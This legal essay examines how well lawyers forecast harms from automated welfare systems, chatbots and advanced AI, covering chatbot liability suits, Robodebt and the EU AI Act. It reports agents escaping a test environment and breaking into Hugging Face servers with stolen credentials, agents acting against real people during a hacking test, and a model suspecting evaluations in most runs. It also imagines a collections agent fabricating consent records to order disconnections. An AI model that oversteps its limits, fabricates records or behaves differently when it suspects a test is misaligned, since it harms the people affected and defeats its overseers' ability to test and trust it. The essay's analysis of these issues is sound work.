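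A lawyer could have predicted this result without knowing anything about language models. Canadian law already made a business liable for carelessly giving customers wrong information, and the chatbot was part of the airline's website. On a related question, a 1999 American model statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, provided that software could form a contract that no person had reviewed. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its legal reasoning was routine.

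Forecasts about defamation have done less well. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that AI companies could be liable for false statements their models made about real people. He thought a general disclaimer would not protect them, and that Section 230, the US statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, probably would not either. The case against a company would be strongest if it knew about a particular falsehood and let the model repeat it.

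*Walters v. OpenAI* was an early test of Volokh's analysis. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and ChatGPT had warned him about errors. Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction, so the court did not rule on the situation Volokh thought most dangerous for companies, in which they are told of a false statement and fail to act. Volokh was right that ordinary defamation law would apply, but the court gave the warnings more weight than he had.

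The most serious cases concern self-harm. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley considered whether a chatbot's maker could be liable for a death. They expected the answer to depend on technical details of the design, and saw many obstacles to holding anyone liable. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son.

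According to the court records summarised in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product, so product liability law did not apply. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

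This supports the forecast that design would matter. The court never ruled on whether the design had caused the death, because Garcia and the defendants settled. The settlement also covered other families, and its terms do not appear in the court's records. Garcia's case formally ended on October 15, 2026, three days after the company filed for bankruptcy. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of October 25.

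The main arguments in the Garcia ruling were about free speech and product law, so it provides little evidence about Volokh's prediction. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, goes further than the rulings by writing that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots.

State lawsuits may produce more rulings. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight more states that announced suits on October 14. A state attorney general may have less reason than a grieving family to accept a confidential settlement, so these cases, if they reach judgment, could be a better test of the legal forecasts.

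### Four steps that can fail

A desk-based forecast usually takes four steps, and advanced AI can break each of them.

1. **The lawyer works out what the system will do.** The 2014 proposal for Robodebt described one calculation. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of its uses, and a document listing its intended ones would leave out whatever an agent decides to do along the way.

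2. **The lawyer finds the rule that governs the act.** Few laws say, for example, how long an agent may work before a person has to check it. Without a rule, a lawyer can call something dangerous but not unlawful, and lawyers have no special skill in judging danger.

3. **The lawyer uses similar failures to predict how this system will go wrong.** Citron's warning worked this way, but a new ability may have no close precedent.

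4. **The forecast remains relevant because the system stays the same.** A lawyer who publishes an analysis of a model in March may be describing a version that the developer replaces in June.

Even when a rule exists, whether it applies may depend on somebody's state of mind. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A person who did that would almost certainly have committed a crime. But computer crime laws generally punish people who know they lack permission, and it is hard to say who broke the law if no employee intended the break-in.

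Researchers have tried to help with the third step by automating the search for precedents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a product with recorded AI incidents and, by default, returns the five most relevant. Another AI model judged its results more relevant than those of a generic baseline in 86.2 percent of comparisons, but nobody checked whether the products later failed in those ways. The tool also ranks whatever incidents it has, so a user may get five precedents for a product that has no useful one. Lawyers can make the same mistake when they look for the nearest case.

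The fourth step can fail even with simple software. Huggins (2025), in *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making*, describes an Australian system that cancelled the benefits of jobseekers who had not met their obligations. In 2022 the law changed to let officials decide whether to cancel, but the software kept cancelling payments without giving anyone that choice, and 964 people lost their payments unlawfully. A lawyer could have found the mistake by comparing the new statute with the old program, but could not check a language model this way because it does not contain a readable rule.

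### Models that suspect a test

Testing a system should reveal some of what a lawyer can't learn from legal analysis alone, but it works less well when the system can tell that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

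A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, so its suspicion does not show that the test results are wrong. But it makes good results less reassuring. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing in 1,000 test runs, testers would expect about 20 failures. If it suspects a test in 960 of the runs, only 40 can reveal the problem, and there is a 45 percent chance (0.98 to the power of 40) that testers see no failures.

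The main alternative is to monitor an agent as it works. Developers often do this by having a second model read the agent's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026 AISI predicted that this kind of oversight would erode. In December *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The forecast was specific and came true within seven months. The forecasters could test unreleased models, which few legal scholars can do.

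Live tests can also do harm. Amsterdam's pilot exposed real welfare applicants to wrongful investigations. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents given internet access for a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI has since restricted internet access and now monitors the tests in real time. These precautions make testing safer, but restricting a test also makes it less like real use.

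### Carney's invented scheme

Terry Carney ruled against Robodebt's averaging in 2017. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he assumes that a bad system already exists and asks whether the safeguards would catch it, rather than predicting what will go wrong. He suggests two versions of such a system, one with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and one that uses machine learning or a large language model. He leaves out the illegality because only a court ruling on the law stopped Robodebt. He then asks four questions about Australia's reforms.

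People probably would not find out how the system works. From December 10, 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose that they use software for significant decisions about individuals, but not how the software works. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's advice to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so crucial details could stay hidden in those documents.

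People could get a decision reviewed, and the new Administrative Review Tribunal has closed the loopholes that the department exploited during Robodebt. But very few people seek review. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 of Robodebt's 794,000 false debts reached the tribunal.

One person's success might help everybody else, because the tribunal's leaders can now refer a recurring problem to ministers or to the revived Administrative Review Council, and a department has three months to report what it has done. Their first referral concerned earnings that Centrelink had assigned to the wrong fortnight, but the Council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful benefit cancellations that Huggins describes.

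Governments have a mixed record of fixing these problems. Officials suspended debt recovery fairly quickly after a 2024 ruling on the misassigned earnings, but the employment department was very slow to stop the unlawful cancellations. In Britain, the government refused to change a similar feature of its main benefit because rebuilding the system would have cost too much.

Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better but do much less about errors that affect thousands of people at once. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers and checks that do not depend on anyone complaining. He does not expect much from consulting the public in advance, because governments keep large savings measures secret until they announce the budget.

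The method doesn't require a precedent, access to the code, or a correct prediction of which system somebody will build. But Carney both invented the scheme and judged whether the reforms would catch it, and an author who liked the reforms might have invented one that they would. The method also doesn't estimate how likely such a scheme is. A fairer version would have one person invent the flaw and another defend the safeguards.

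### The same questions for an AI agent

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company uses an AI agent to collect late payments. The agent can write to customers, agree on instalments and order disconnections, but it can disconnect only customers who have missed an instalment they agreed to by phone. The company measures the agent by how much it collects. After an update, the agent fabricates records of phone agreements with 6,000 customers because they let it order disconnections.

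Customers would know from the company's website that it uses AI, but each would see only one mistaken record. If one in 2,000 sought outside review, as with Robodebt, there would be three cases. Those three people would probably win, since the phone company's records would show no call. Existing consumer law covers false claims of consent, so a lawyer could forecast this part confidently.

The three rulings would do little for the other 5,997. They might come months apart, and the errors might look unrelated. By the third ruling, the company might be using a newer model that no longer makes these errors, so nobody could reproduce the problem. The company also profits from the disconnections, as Michigan's agency did from false fraud findings, so it has little reason to look for more errors.

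The exercise suggests a safeguard that doesn't require predicting the agent's behaviour. The disconnection system could reject any order unless the phone network's log, which the agent can't edit, shows a call. A lawyer could propose this after asking what the company has to prove and who creates the evidence. The safeguard would stop this trick but not all others. The agent might still call people late at night and pressure them into agreeing.

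### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act writes into law a forecast of where AI is likely to cause harm, but not how it will do so. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, policing, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses was a reasonable prediction of where harm would occur, partly because harm had already occurred in several of these areas. The list would cover the Dutch childcare benefits model, Rotterdam's model and many credit scores. But the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only applies rules written by people. Robodebt and MiDAS, two of the worst failures, only applied such rules, so the Act would probably not cover them.

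Lawmakers had to keep adding harms to the EU's AI Act that the first draft missed. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. EU governments and the Parliament added one before the Act became law in 2024, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). A ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, came only with the 2026 amendments, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). Companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list, although the Act separately bans AI that causes serious harm by exploiting people's age.

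The same amendments postponed the rules on high-risk uses:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on the worst practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans added in 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

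The rules were originally due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. One reason for it was that the European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that companies need. They published the first standard in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the delay only postpones the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

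Carney objects to risk categories in welfare for a different reason. Centrelink's mistake about which fortnight earnings belonged to was small each time, and an official might well have called it low-risk, but it produced at least 100,000 wrong payments. A list of uses partly avoids this problem because it covers benefits whatever the amount, but it would miss a system that makes small errors in an unlisted area.

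The list can't yet be judged as a forecast. Its rules do not yet apply, and we could identify a false alarm only if somebody examined the listed systems and found them harmless. Because the list is law, it has been adopted more fully than any warning in the seven cases, but it has not yet required anyone to change a high-risk system.

### Warnings from inside the laboratories

As with Robodebt, the people who know most about advanced AI work for the organisations that build it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The researchers accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni says he removed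 sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. The company did not say publicly what the researchers had disclosed, and companies do need to protect some information. There is no public evidence that it suppressed a particular warning, as Australian officials did with the legal advice on Robodebt. That concealment became clear only because a Royal Commission could compel witnesses and documents. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to outside reviewers, and the researchers say they fear this.

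A hypothetical example illustrates the limits of voluntary access. A developer lets an outside evaluator study its internal data, and the evaluator concludes that the developer's models are improving much faster than they were a year earlier, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Before the evaluator publishes its report, the developer removes the most informative evidence, saying it would help competitors.

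The developer's reason may be genuine, and the evaluator, unlike the Hague judges who ruled on SyRI, has seen the evidence. But readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. The evaluator has some independence, but it depends on the developer for access and cannot make the developer do anything.

Suppose the developer's own safety policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which counts expected as well as observed progress, and the developer announces that it has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, not what current ones have done. This would be nearly the opposite of the seven cases, in which officials mostly waited for proof of harm. Acting on a forecast makes sense when waiting could be dangerous.

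A threshold based on what the company expects is also harder for outsiders to check than a claim about what a model has done, which anyone with the data can test. A less cautious developer could use similar wording to say that it does not expect to cross a line. If it misled investors this way in a securities filing, it could be liable under ordinary law. A lawyer could therefore forecast the consequences of a false statement about the threshold much better than the consequences of crossing it.

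### Whether welfare scandals are the right comparison

It is reasonable to think that we can learn little about advanced AI from welfare scandals. Carney writes that it was a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making. The cause was a government that ignored its lawyers, and it could have sent unlawful letters without automation. Also, none of these systems could recognise an audit and behave differently during it.

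The harms may differ too. Wrongful debts reached identifiable people one letter at a time, so courts could later order refunds, though nothing could compensate for the deaths. A disaster caused by advanced AI might be sudden and worldwide, leaving nobody able to sue or hold an inquiry. Carney discusses Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who argues that rules on AI should give more weight to worst-case outcomes. If Kolt is right, knowing how often lawyers foresaw recoverable harms would be of limited use, even if researchers could calculate it. A method that misses one harm in ten may be acceptable for benefit letters but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

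The seven cases are of little help in predicting how advanced AI will fail or how much damage it will do. A lawyer could not have learned from them that agents would break out of a test and into another company's servers. They are more useful for predicting what happens after someone notices a problem. The dispute over the dismissed researchers was about who could share information with outsiders, and the same question mattered in Horizon and the childcare benefits affair.

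However, many industries have concealed faults, so that pattern isn't special to welfare. For rare disasters, aviation and nuclear power may be better comparisons, because their regulators can demand evidence before anything goes wrong and investigate near misses. An AI developer can still largely decide which outsiders see its evidence, as OpenAI did when it brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.
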